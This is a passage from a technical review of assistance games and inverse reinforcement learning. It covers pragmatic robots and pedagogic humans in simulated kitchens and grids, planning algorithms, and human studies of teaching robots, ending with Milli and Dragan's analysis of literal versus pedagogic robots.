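Fisac and colleagues tested the equilibrium in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, so the human can't finish either meal alone.

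In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes that they want salad. On the second turn, the human waits. The literal robot assumes that the human acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, so the human might be leaving the robot to add the spinach. It never works out that they want soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so it concludes that they want soup and finishes the meal. The human acts the same way in both cases, so the results differ only because the robots interpret those actions differently.

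Fisac and colleagues then solved games with four recipes, all equally likely at the start. These are the chances of cooking the right one:

| Human's rationality | Expert human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

At β = 1 the human acts so randomly that neither pair does much better than a one-in-four guess. As the human becomes more reliable, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair improves much faster than the other pair. With a fairly noisy human (β = 2.5), it does about as well as the other pair does with a perfect human.

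The human and the robot both behave differently between the two columns, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from the robot. It also reports success under ideal conditions, where the robot knows the human's strategy and the value of β.

### Planning for more recipes

Four recipes may not sound like many, but solving even small games was difficult at the time, because the coordinator who plans for both players has so many rules to consider. If |A_H| and |A_R| are the numbers of actions available to each player and |Θ| is the number of possible values of θ, the coordinator has

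|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

options at each step. The method of Malik and colleagues reduces this to |A_R|.

Their planner considers complete plans for the robot. A plan σ consists of an action now and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each action the human might take. For example, the robot might prepare meat, then prepare bread if the human prepares bread, or tomatoes if the human prepares tomatoes. Once the plan is fixed, the human's problem is easy. They know θ, so they can look up what each action would lead to:

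Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) α(s′), summed over the next states s′.

T is the probability of reaching s′, and α(s′) is the value of continuing from there with the follow-up plan v(a_H). The state s here includes θ. A rational human takes the action with the highest Q_H. Malik and colleagues built this assumption into the *Bellman update*, the step that computes the value of acting now from the value of what comes next. They proved that planning with the modified update still finds an optimal policy.

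The same shortcut works for an imperfect human. The planner replaces the best action with an average over all the human's actions, weighted by their probabilities. Malik and colleagues' method works with any human model in which those probabilities depend on Q_H, including the Boltzmann model.

Planning this way also avoids the circular reasoning about beliefs, because a plan specifies directly how the robot will reply to each action. In the block-building game with β = 1, the plan of always adding a block at the side earns an average of 1.76 points. The plan of always finishing the L earns 1.6, since it always works for someone who wants an L but never for anyone else. The planner therefore picks the first plan, which lets the human teach.

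Malik and colleagues timed both methods on a kitchen with two ingredients. Each player could prepare either ingredient or do nothing, so the new method always had three options per step:

| Recipes | Options per step, standard method | Time, standard method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
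| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues combined their update with approximate tree search. With two recipes and six or seven ingredients, this combination was the only one of three search methods to solve the game within 30,000 samples.

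### Waiting for a sandwich

Solving these larger games let Malik and colleagues study how the players communicated. In their kitchen game, the meal is either a sandwich or soup. Both need bread and meat, but only soup needs tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat.

A human who isn't trying to teach picks at random from the ingredients in their meal. Soup has three ingredients and a sandwich has two, so the probability of picking bread is one third for soup and one half for a sandwich. If the robot initially considers the meals equally likely and sees the human prepare bread, the probability it assigns to soup falls to 40 per cent, even if the human wants soup.

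In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup always starts by preparing tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits on the first turn. The robot knows that a human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes, so it infers from the wait that the human wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste time if the human were cooking alone, but the pair can still make the sandwich, because it takes only three units of ingredients and two players with two turns each can prepare four.

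Malik and colleagues say that the human waits because preparing an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. I think this depends on what the robot expects. If the robot knows that people who want soup always start with tomatoes, then preparing bread would identify a sandwich just as well as waiting does.

They then fixed the number of ingredients at three and varied the number of recipes. The pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right meal every time, while the expert human and literal robot failed up to half the time.

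### Recipes and reward features

This seems to conflict with the grid experiment of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where the advantage of teaching narrowed on two of the three measures when the number of features rose from three to ten. In the kitchen, the advantage seems to appear only when there are a fair number of possible goals. When Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study with people, the pragmatic robot did better only with five recipes, the most they tried.

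However, adding a recipe is a much smaller change than adding a feature. A sixth recipe adds one possible reward function, while a new feature multiplies the number of them, because its weight can combine with every setting of the others. Ten features that are each either safe or dangerous allow 1,024 reward functions, whereas the robot in the largest timed kitchen had to choose between six.

The scoring also differs, because a near miss can still earn reward on the grid but earns nothing in the kitchen. Adding a recipe that shares ingredients with an old one can therefore make a previously safe guess fail completely. As the list of recipes grows, a literal robot has more ways to confuse them, and it earns nothing each time it guesses wrong.

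The teacher on the grid gives one demonstration and then has to let the robot act alone, while in the kitchen both players adapt and the human keeps acting until the meal is finished. The human's strategy in the kitchen is also exactly optimal, while the teacher on the grid uses an approximation.

The advantage of teaching in the kitchen can't keep growing, though. With three ingredients and the option to wait, the human has four possible moves, so a single move can distinguish at most four recipes. If there are more, some recipes must share a move. This does no harm if the robot's next step is the same for all of them, just as the robot in the factory didn't need to distinguish θ = 0 from θ = 0.3. But if they need different next steps, the robot has to guess. So I expect the benefit of teaching to grow at first, as literal robots become confused, and to shrink once the human runs out of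 distinct moves. Neither experiment covers enough of the range to test this.

### How much of the gain comes from the robot?

A pair of strategies can do well because the human sends clearer signals or because the robot interprets them better. When Malik and colleagues combined human and robot strategies from different pairs, the human's strategy affected performance more than the robot's.

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, found something closer to the opposite. They simulated two robot arms, a teacher and a learner, that arrange three blocks into any of 35 configurations. One arrangement can satisfy several goals, so a demonstration is often ambiguous. If the red and green blocks are already together and the teacher moves the blue one next to them, the goal could be to put blue beside green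 or beside red.

The naive teacher learned to achieve every goal. The pedagogical teacher also received a bonus during training whenever it could correctly infer its own goal from what it had just done. When two goals were easy to confuse, this bonus reduced the share of ambiguous demonstrations from 64 per cent for the naive teacher to 9 per cent for the pedagogical teacher.

The pragmatic learner received the same kind of bonus while it practised. The scores below multiply how often the learner inferred the teacher's goal by how often it could achieve the goals itself:

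| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher, and changing both helped most. The differences shrank as the number of demonstrations grew, which fits the idea that teaching matters most when the learner has few demonstrations.

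But Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use "pragmatic" differently. Their learner first learns to act in ways that make its own goals easy to recognise, then interprets the teacher's actions by inferring what goal it would have had in taking them. It does this without a model of the teacher or any expectation of being taught, which is why it does better even with a naive teacher. The experiment shows that how a learner interprets demonstrations can matter a great deal, but it doesn't test the equilibrium of Fisac and colleagues.

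### A ceiling on a literal robot's belief

In the block-building game, a literal robot can fail no matter how well the human teaches. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derived a general formula for this limit.

Suppose the human wants θ*, and k different actions are equally good first steps towards it. Another goal, θ′, has m equally good first steps, and these include all k of the others. A perfectly rational human who ignores the robot picks at random among the best actions, so any one of the shared actions has probability 1/k under θ* and 1/m under θ′. If b(θ) is the robot's initial belief in each goal, Bayes' rule gives its belief in θ* after seeing a shared action as

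m·b(θ*) / (m·b(θ*) + k·b(θ′)).

This is always below 1, and the human has no better action, because every good first step towards θ* is also a good first step towards θ′. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it an *inference ceiling*. Expecting the human to be more rational only brings the robot's belief closer to the ceiling.

In the block-building game, the second shape has one good first step (k = 1) and the L has two (m = 2). If b is the robot's initial belief in the second shape, the ceiling is 2b/(1 + b). A belief of 0.2 can therefore rise only to 0.33, as seen earlier, and a belief of 0.01 only to 0.02. The robot will build the second shape only if its belief in it exceeds one half.

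The formula works for any number of goals, and the ceiling can be much lower when there are more of them. If ten equally likely goals all have the same set of best first steps, a literal robot's belief in the right goal stays at 10 per cent after the human's first action.

### Four levels of reasoning

A pragmatic robot can break through the ceiling, but it needs to know how a teacher would choose between actions that are equally good for the task. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot works this out by imagining a series of simpler players:

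1. An expert human does the task and ignores the robot.
2. A literal robot assumes that it is watching this expert.
3. A pedagogic human chooses the action that will get the best response from the literal robot.
4. A pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching this teacher.

In the third step, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the imagined literal robot make mistakes and give it its own rationality coefficient. If this robot always took its best action, it would finish the L whatever the human did, and the human would have no reason to prefer either position. This would be the useless fixed point from earlier.

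Suppose that this coefficient is 1 and that the robot's initial belief in the second shape is 0.2. After a block at the side, the literal robot adds another one there 34 per cent of the time. After a block on top, it makes the mistake of adding another on top 12 per cent of the time. These are the human's expected scores:

| Human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Second shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
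| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the second shape should now place their block at the side, while someone who wants the L should place it on top, because the literal robot is then less likely to spoil the L. The pragmatic robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that the person wants the second shape.

The robot should be more confident the more reliably people follow these preferences. According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulas, the robot's belief in the second shape after seeing a block at the side is 31 per cent if the human's rationality coefficient is 1, which is no higher than the literal robot's maximum. It rises to 53 per cent at a coefficient of 3, 71 per cent at 5 and 95 per cent at 10. As in ChefWorld, expecting to be taught helps little when the human's choices are very noisy.

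The required coefficient is much larger when the robot starts out nearly certain of the wrong goal. With an initial belief of 0.2, a coefficient of about 2.7 is enough to raise the belief to one half. With an initial belief of 0.01, it takes about 270, because the imagined literal robot finishes the L almost regardless of what the human does, so someone who wants an L has hardly any reason to prefer the top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that, for any initial belief below one third, the required coefficient also grows exponentially as the imagined literal robot becomes more reliable.

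Their algorithm avoids this problem by treating the human as perfectly rational. Even a tiny preference then determines the human's choice, so a single block at the side convinces the robot completely, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac see this as a safety benefit, because the human can always correct the robot's initial belief. But someone who wanted an L and wasn't trying to teach would convince the robot just as completely.

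### When one round is enough

In principle, the reasoning could continue to a human who teaches the pragmatic robot, a robot that expects this, and so on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that it can stop at the fourth level in what they call *action-separable* games. In these games, the pedagogic human's best actions for different goals must never overlap, so each of those actions identifies one goal. The pair must also be able to earn as much reward with teaching as they could if the robot had known the goal from the start.

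The human's first action identifies the goal, so the robot then acts as if it had known the goal from the start. Because the first action loses no reward, the pair earns as much as a fully informed pair could. No other strategies can earn more, so neither player has a reason to switch.

Checking whether a game qualifies takes a number of operations proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|. With six goals and six actions each for the human and the robot, that product is 216, whereas the coordinator in the standard method would have 279,936 options at every step of the game.

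The class is narrow, however. No two goals can share an action, so the human needs at least as many actions as there are goals. A person on the grid has only five moves, so they can't identify one of 1,024 reward functions in a single step. The factory doesn't qualify either, because teaching there gives up some reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work games in which goals share signals and the robot needs several steps to tell them apart.

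All their experiments use the two-goal block-building game. They varied the robot's initial belief and both rationality coefficients and plotted the resulting beliefs. As the proofs predict, the literal robot's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty as the human became more rational. The plots were calculated from the formulas, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show whether people would choose the same signals.

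### Larger games

For games outside this class, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, worked out how much an efficient method can guarantee. In each round of their game, the human learns their goal and acts, and then the assistant responds. Even with only six possible goals and four actions per player, there are 4⁶ × 4⁴ = 1,048,576 possible pairs of strategies.

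Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, like Malik and colleagues, use the fact that the human's reply is easy to find once the assistant's strategy is fixed. The remaining problem is to choose the assistant's response to each human action. Each additional signal helps less if the existing ones already serve most goals, and problems with this structure have good approximate solutions. Their algorithms let both players learn as they go, and over many rounds the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are equal, though particular games may be much easier.

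Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) gave up such guarantees in *AssistanceZero* and approximately solved a far larger game. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plans tries to help. The building area has 1,100 cells, each holding one of ten block types (counting air), and each player has more than 20,000 possible actions. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

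No program could keep a separate probability for each of those goals. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict which type of block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. It then searches through possible actions, using these predictions to estimate the reward. A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to predict and to act at the same time, gave almost no help. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and reduced the reward, so it learned to build very little.

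The assistant can help before it knows which of the game's more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities the person has in mind, because every correct block earns reward. For example, it can dig the foundations long before it knows what the roof looks like. The person also keeps building and can correct mistakes. In one case the assistant made the walls too high, the person removed a single block, and the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

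With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. In a study, 16 real people rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that kind of help.

However, this assistant isn't part of a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. Laidlaw and colleagues built a fixed model of a person, then trained the assistant as an approximate best response to it. The model starts from an imitation of real players and uses search to choose actions that earn more reward. The search assumes that the other player will do nothing, so the simulated person never plans its actions to teach the assistant.

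Laidlaw and colleagues also tried models of people who maximise reward, with or without some randomness. These models predicted real players' actions poorly and built much faster than people do, and the assistants trained with them were the least helpful. This is a concern for other work in this area, which mostly relies on Boltzmann-rational models of humans. A robot may gain little from expecting to be taught if its model of the teacher doesn't match how real people act.

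The imitation-based model may still include some teaching. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it on 18 recordings of five people, and in half of these a human assistant who couldn't see the plans helped. If the players placed some blocks to show the assistant what they wanted, the model could have learned to copy those placements without representing their purpose.

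## Do people teach robots and other learners this way?

The simulated teachers described so far choose their actions with a formula. Laidlaw and colleagues found that some standard formulas for human behaviour predict real players badly, so it matters whether people teach anything like these simulated teachers. The most direct tests use simple grid games in which some people just do a task and others show somebody else how to do it.

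### A formula for showing

The model in *Showing versus Doing* has three parts. A person who is only doing the task is Boltzmann-rational, so they usually take good paths. An observer who assumes this watches the path and uses Bayes' rule to work out which reward parameters θ the person has, starting with equal belief in each possibility. A person who is showing the task picks a path τ according to how strongly it would convince this observer of the true θ:

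P_show(τ | θ) = P_observe(θ | τ)^α / Σ P_observe(θ | τ′)^α, summed over all paths τ′.

The exponent α sets how selective the teacher is. At α = 0 the teacher picks a path at random, at α = 1 they pick each path with probability proportional to the belief it would produce, and at very high values they nearly always pick the most convincing one.

Take a grid three cells wide and two high. The person starts in the middle of the bottom row and wants to reach X, in the top left corner. Another possible goal, Y, is in the top right corner. Suppose that someone just doing the task takes each of the two short routes to X 40 per cent of the time and ends up at Y by mistake in the other 20 per cent:

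| Path | Doing the task | Observer's belief in X | Showing, α = 1 | Showing, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up to X | 40% | 89% | 44% | 73% |
| Up, then left to X | 40% | 73% | 36% | 27% |
| Up, then right to Y | 15% | 27% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Right, then up to Y | 5% | 11% | 6% | under 0.1% |

The two routes to X are equally good for someone who only wants to get there. But the top middle cell is also on the way to Y, so going through it leaves the observer less sure which of the two the person is heading to. The teacher therefore prefers to go left first.

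The formula has no term for the reward the teacher collects. A teacher with α = 1 ends up at the wrong goal about as often as someone who isn't teaching at all. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) instead gave the teacher, at each step, the ordinary reward plus κ times the rise in the observer's belief in the truth, where κ sets how much the teacher cares about informing the observer. This model is closer to CIRL, except that CIRL has no separate reward for informing the robot.

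### Clearer paths to a goal

The first experiment in *Showing versus Doing* used a grid with three possible goals. The researchers recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 59. Everyone knew which goal had the reward. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group expected a bonus based on how well a partner, who didn't know where the reward was, would do after seeing their moves.

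People could reach one of the goals by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going up first was clearer, because going right first also looked like the start of a walk to a different goal. A second goal offered a similar choice. Over three rounds with each of these goals, people in the showing group took the clearer path 1.82 times on average (61 per cent), compared with 1.05 times (35 per cent) in the doing group. The difference is large, but people who were trying to teach still took the less clear path about two times in five. They may have seen little need to do better, since reaching the goal already revealed where it was.

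The model predicted no difference for the third goal. However, people in the showing group swerved on the way there more often, on an average of 0.83 rounds compared with 0.26 in the other group. The researchers suggest that these people were trying to signal that they were heading directly for it. The researchers noticed this pattern in the paths before they tested it, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

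### Safe and dangerous colours

The second experiment is closer to the problem of learning reward parameters. People moved around a grid of coloured tiles towards a yellow goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and blue tiles were each either safe, worth 0 points, or dangerous, worth −2. Each person played one round with each of the eight possible reward functions. The researchers again recruited 60 people and analysed data from 58. Half of these people just did the task, while the other half also expected a partner to watch them and then apply what the partner had learned to a different grid. The partner would gain little from only copying the path, because the new grid required knowing which colours were safe.

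People in the doing group took efficient routes. People in the showing group visited a greater variety of colours, and after reaching a coloured tile they spent more of their remaining moves on coloured tiles (87 per cent, compared with 82 per cent in the doing group). They also revisited places an average of 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 in the doing group.

Going back and forth makes sense if the observer treats each move as new evidence. If stepping onto orange is twice as likely when orange is safe as when it is dangerous, one step raises an undecided observer's belief that orange is safe from 50 to 67 per cent. Three steps raise it to 89 per cent, provided that the moves in between aren't evidence either way.

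In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) used the same data to test whether people who try to teach simply move more erratically. They fitted two models to each person, one in which the person plans only for reward and one in which the person also plans for an observer's beliefs. Both models allowed for random mistakes. Including beliefs significantly improved the fit for the showing group (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not for the doing group (p = .15).

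The two groups won about the same number of points (p = .80). Safe tiles and extra moves carried no penalty, so people could teach without giving up any points. In the factory, by contrast, a teacher has to make slightly less valuable items. The coloured-tile experiment shows that people will put extra effort into a lesson, but not that they will give up reward when the lesson is worth it, or that they can judge when it is.

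A later experiment by Ho and colleagues comes closer to testing this. Some tiles let people jump over dangerous ones, but the jumps could fail, so showing an observer how these tiles worked was risky. Of the models compared, only the full model, in which people plan how their actions will affect an observer's beliefs, predicted how people would act. But people were teaching the observer how the world works, not what is rewarding.

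### Would a robot learn more from these demonstrations?

*Showing versus Doing* also used the coloured-tile demonstrations to test a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the person is only doing the task. The algorithm's estimates were closer to the true weights overall when it learned from the showing group. This is the closest thing to a human-teacher version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid experiment, and it also suggests that a robot can benefit from a person's attempt to teach even if it interprets the demonstrations literally.

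The algorithm had some help, however, because the researchers didn't let it give any tile except the goal a positive weight. Without this limit, it could have concluded that orange tiles were worth seeking out, since a person who keeps stepping on orange to show that it is safe looks a lot like a person who enjoys orange. The researchers also measured the distance between the estimated and true weights, not the reward that a robot would lose by acting on the estimates. On Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid, the two could differ a great deal.

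The demonstrators had some advantages too. Before the main rounds, they had all practised learning which colours were safe and then using that knowledge on a new grid, so they had been in the learner's position. They also knew exactly which three facts their partner was missing. But they thought their partner was a person, and the algorithm received their demonstrations only afterwards, so the experiment can't show how they would have taught a robot.

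### Knowing that someone is teaching

Pragmatic robots benefit from expecting to be taught, at least in simulation. Ho and colleagues tested whether human observers do too. They showed all 464 demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, eight from each of 58 people, to new observers online. Each observer watched one demonstration and judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous.

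The researchers told some observers, but not others, that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. Both kinds of observer saw demonstrations from both groups of demonstrators, so some people thought they were watching a lesson when the demonstrator had only been doing the task. Two observers saw each demonstration under each instruction, for a total of about 1,850 people.

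A demonstration from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while telling the observer to expect a lesson multiplied them by only 1.14. An observer who would otherwise be right 75 per cent of the time would be right about 82 per cent of the time with the first change and about 77 per cent with the second. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the demonstrator did, which fits Malik and colleagues' finding in the simulated kitchen that the human's strategy mattered more than the robot's.

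Expecting a lesson increased observers' confidence about as much as watching a real lesson did, but it increased their accuracy much less. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence rose by 3.6 points when observers expected a lesson and by 3.3 points when they watched a real one.

In theory, expecting a lesson should help an observer most when the demonstrator is teaching, and could mislead the observer when the demonstrator isn't. Ho and colleagues found no significant evidence of this pattern in observers' accuracy (p = .52). Observers who weren't told about teaching may have suspected it anyway, and they may also have been able to recognize teaching from the demonstrator's movements. When the researchers tested the demonstrations on a model observer that allowed for both teaching and ordinary action, those from the showing group scored as more deliberately informative.

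### Twelve people cook with two robots

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which the learner was a virtual robot. Twelve people cooked with it in the kitchen game, using three ingredients. The robot moved first, and each player could prepare one ingredient in each of two steps, so the human couldn't finish a meal alone.

Each person played with two robots, a pragmatic one and a literal one. The researchers introduced the pragmatic robot, which was trained on the optimal CIRL solution, as a "student" that expected teaching. They introduced the literal robot, which was trained with IRL, as an "observer" that would learn by watching people do the task as well as they could. Everyone played four rounds with each robot, with two, three, four and five possible recipes. Half of the players started with the pragmatic robot and half with the literal one.

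Over all the rounds, the pragmatic robot's advantage was only marginally significant (p = .08). The advantage depended on the number of recipes (p = .002). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but with five the pragmatic robot helped people make the right meal significantly more often. Nine of the twelve participants also found it easier to work with, and ten preferred it.

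People knew which robot was designed to learn from teaching, yet many reported acting in much the same way with both. One person had picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" whichever robot they were working with. If these descriptions are accurate, people taught by default and didn't adjust to the literal robot, even after the researchers had told them how it learned. The pragmatic robot would then have done better because it learned more from the same actions.

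Twelve people are too few to settle any of this. Each person played only one round per robot with five recipes, so the one significant comparison is based on 24 attempts. Ten of the players had a technical background, which may have helped them think about what a robot would infer. The robots' labels could also have affected how people rated them, since a "student" sounds more cooperative than an "observer". Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary", which fits the data better than their claim that it provides strong evidence for CIRL in practice. They also point out that a two-step task may make teaching unusually easy, because people don't have to plan a lesson over many moves.

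### Teaching a robot across the table

People also change their demonstrations for physical robots, but not always in ways that the grid models describe. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) asked 59 adults with no robot experience to teach a full-size humanoid robot eight everyday actions. Only the end position mattered for some actions, such as hanging up a phone, while the movement itself mattered for others, such as wiping a window with a sponge.

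After each demonstration, the robot either copied the whole movement or moved the object straight to its final position. The person could then demonstrate again or move on. People gave an average of 1.56 demonstrations when the robot copied the movement and 2.64 when it moved the object straight there. They gave the most, 2.99, when the movement mattered and the robot left it out. So people noticed what the robot seemed to have missed and demonstrated it again.

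People also responded to the robot's gaze. When its eyes followed the object, they moved the object at 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.32 when the robot stared at a fixed point. But they didn't move it significantly faster when the robot looked around at random than when its eyes followed the object. They may have been reacting to how alert the robot seemed rather than to any sign of what it understood.

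The robot learned nothing, because the researchers had decided in advance how it would respond to each action. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In several of them the robot wasn't learning either, but its gaze and apparent responses were enough to make people exaggerate their actions and change their timing.

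These studies show that people want to help a robot learn, but Vollmer and colleagues didn't test whether slower or repeated demonstrations would have taught it more. In the coloured-tile game, a person teaches by choosing an informative path. Slowing down doesn't change the path, so a robot that looks only at the path would learn nothing more from a slower demonstration. If speed were one of the robot's features, the robot might conclude that the person prefers the object to move slowly.

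### How untrained people demonstrate

More recent work suggests that untrained people often give demonstrations that are hard for robots to learn from. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected 40 demonstrations in a public space from non-experts, who controlled a robot to add toppings to ice cream. People approached the task in several ways. Some of their inefficient actions were slips with the controls, but others were deliberate experiments to see what would happen. A Boltzmann-rational model would treat these experiments as random mistakes.

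A demonstration can also complete the task and still teach the robot poorly. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, simulated demonstrations that all completed the task but varied in path, timing or the angle at which the robot touched the object. This variation lowered the robot's later success rate by an average of 70 percentage points. In their study with 20 novices, robots taught to handle blocks by untrained people succeeded far less often than robots taught by people who had practised with guidance.

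In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) likewise found that novices had difficulty giving effective demonstrations in two experiments, with 30 and 36 people. A common problem is that people leave out some situations. For example, someone teaching a robot to pick plants from a tray might never show it how to reach one of the corners.

The robots in these last two studies learned how to move instead of inferring what the person valued, so the results don't carry over directly to IRL. Variation in timing may affect a robot that copies movements much more than one that estimates reward weights, but demonstrations that leave out situations would hurt both kinds of learning.

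People teach well with coloured tiles and badly with robot arms. One difference is how much they know about the learner. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) points out that human students nod, fidget and look confused, while a robot that learns from demonstrations usually gives its teacher no sign of what it has understood. People also know much less about how robots learn than about how other people learn. In the tile game they didn't need to know how their partner learned, because they knew from the rules what their partner had to find out.

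People who can choose how to teach a robot might not demonstrate at all. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two robots at different stages of learning and asked how they would help. Their 204 answers fell into five groups: praise or criticism, corrections, demonstrations, information such as a map of the room, and deliberately leaving the robot alone. Participants could only say what they would do, not do it, but their answers suggest that experiments limited to demonstrations miss much of how people would teach a robot.

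People also seem to use these other methods to communicate. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe an experiment in which people gave rewards to a virtual learner. A beginner got a high reward for a fairly good move, while an expert got a low or even negative reward for the same move, because it should have known better. A learner that took these rewards as a fixed measure of the move's quality would misunderstand them.

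### Three colours and five recipes

These experiments on reward all used small lessons. The goal game had three possible goals, the tile game had eight reward functions built from three colours, and the cooking pilot had at most five recipes. None of the studies varied the number of reward features, so they can't show whether human teaching would lose some of its advantage between three and ten features, as simulated teaching did on most measures in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiment.

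The cooking pilot varied the number of possible goals, but adding a recipe is a much smaller change than adding a feature. With ten colours, people would have to decide which ones mattered most to the learner and keep track of which ones they had already shown. Researchers could test this with few changes to the tile game. They could add colours, keep the number of moves fixed, and see whether an IRL algorithm still learns more from people who are showing the task than from people who are just doing it.

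## What happens when the robot misjudges how a person teaches?

A robot watching a demonstration can't be sure whether the person is teaching, because people teach only some of the time and not always in the way that models predict. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching may read meaning into choices that had none, while one that makes the opposite mistake may miss some of what the person was trying to convey. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared these mistakes and concluded that a designer who is unsure may be safer with a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching.

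### Grass or pavement

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person walk to a goal that is equally easy to reach by either route. If the grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal human takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

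Suppose the robot starts out giving a 50 per cent chance that the grass is off limits, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot treats this choice as twice as likely if the grass is off limits, so it raises that chance to 67 per cent. A pragmatic robot (Milli and Dragan say "pedagogic robot") assumes the person is teaching and would have used the grass if it were allowed, so it becomes certain that the grass is off limits.

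If the person was teaching, the literal robot has inferred too little, because choosing the pavement meant that the grass was forbidden and the robot still thinks there is a one-third chance that it's allowed. The pragmatic robot has inferred too much if the person was just walking. Even when the grass is allowed, half of all literal humans will take the pavement and convince this robot that the grass is forbidden. If one of them crosses the grass the next day, the robot will have seen two walks that can't both happen under its model, whether or not the grass is allowed, so it can't use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe.

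An invented errand illustrates these mistakes with numbers. A short cut over the grass is worth 4 if the grass is allowed and −4 if it isn't, and the pavement is worth 0. The robot can also ask first, which lowers the reward by 1. The literal robot asks after seeing the person take the pavement, because asking is worth a third of a point on average given its belief, while the pragmatic robot never asks.

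| Human | Robot | Reward if grass is allowed | Reward if it isn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 3.5 | −1 | 1.25 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 0 | 1 |

### A proof in three lines

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs rank in this order, allowing for ties, in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. The payoff can be reward, as in CIRL, or the accuracy of the robot's estimate.

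Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the literal robot, which is the best response to H₀. Let H₁ be the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and let R₁ be the pragmatic robot, which is the best response to H₁. If U(H, R) is the payoff that a pair earns, then

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁;
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀;
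- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

The proof holds however irrational the human is, as long as teaching doesn't make things worse. That condition can fail, because someone who picks each demonstration in proportion to how strongly it would make the robot believe in the true reward, as in some models of showing, will sometimes pick one that leaves the robot undecided, which a reliable literal human might almost never do.

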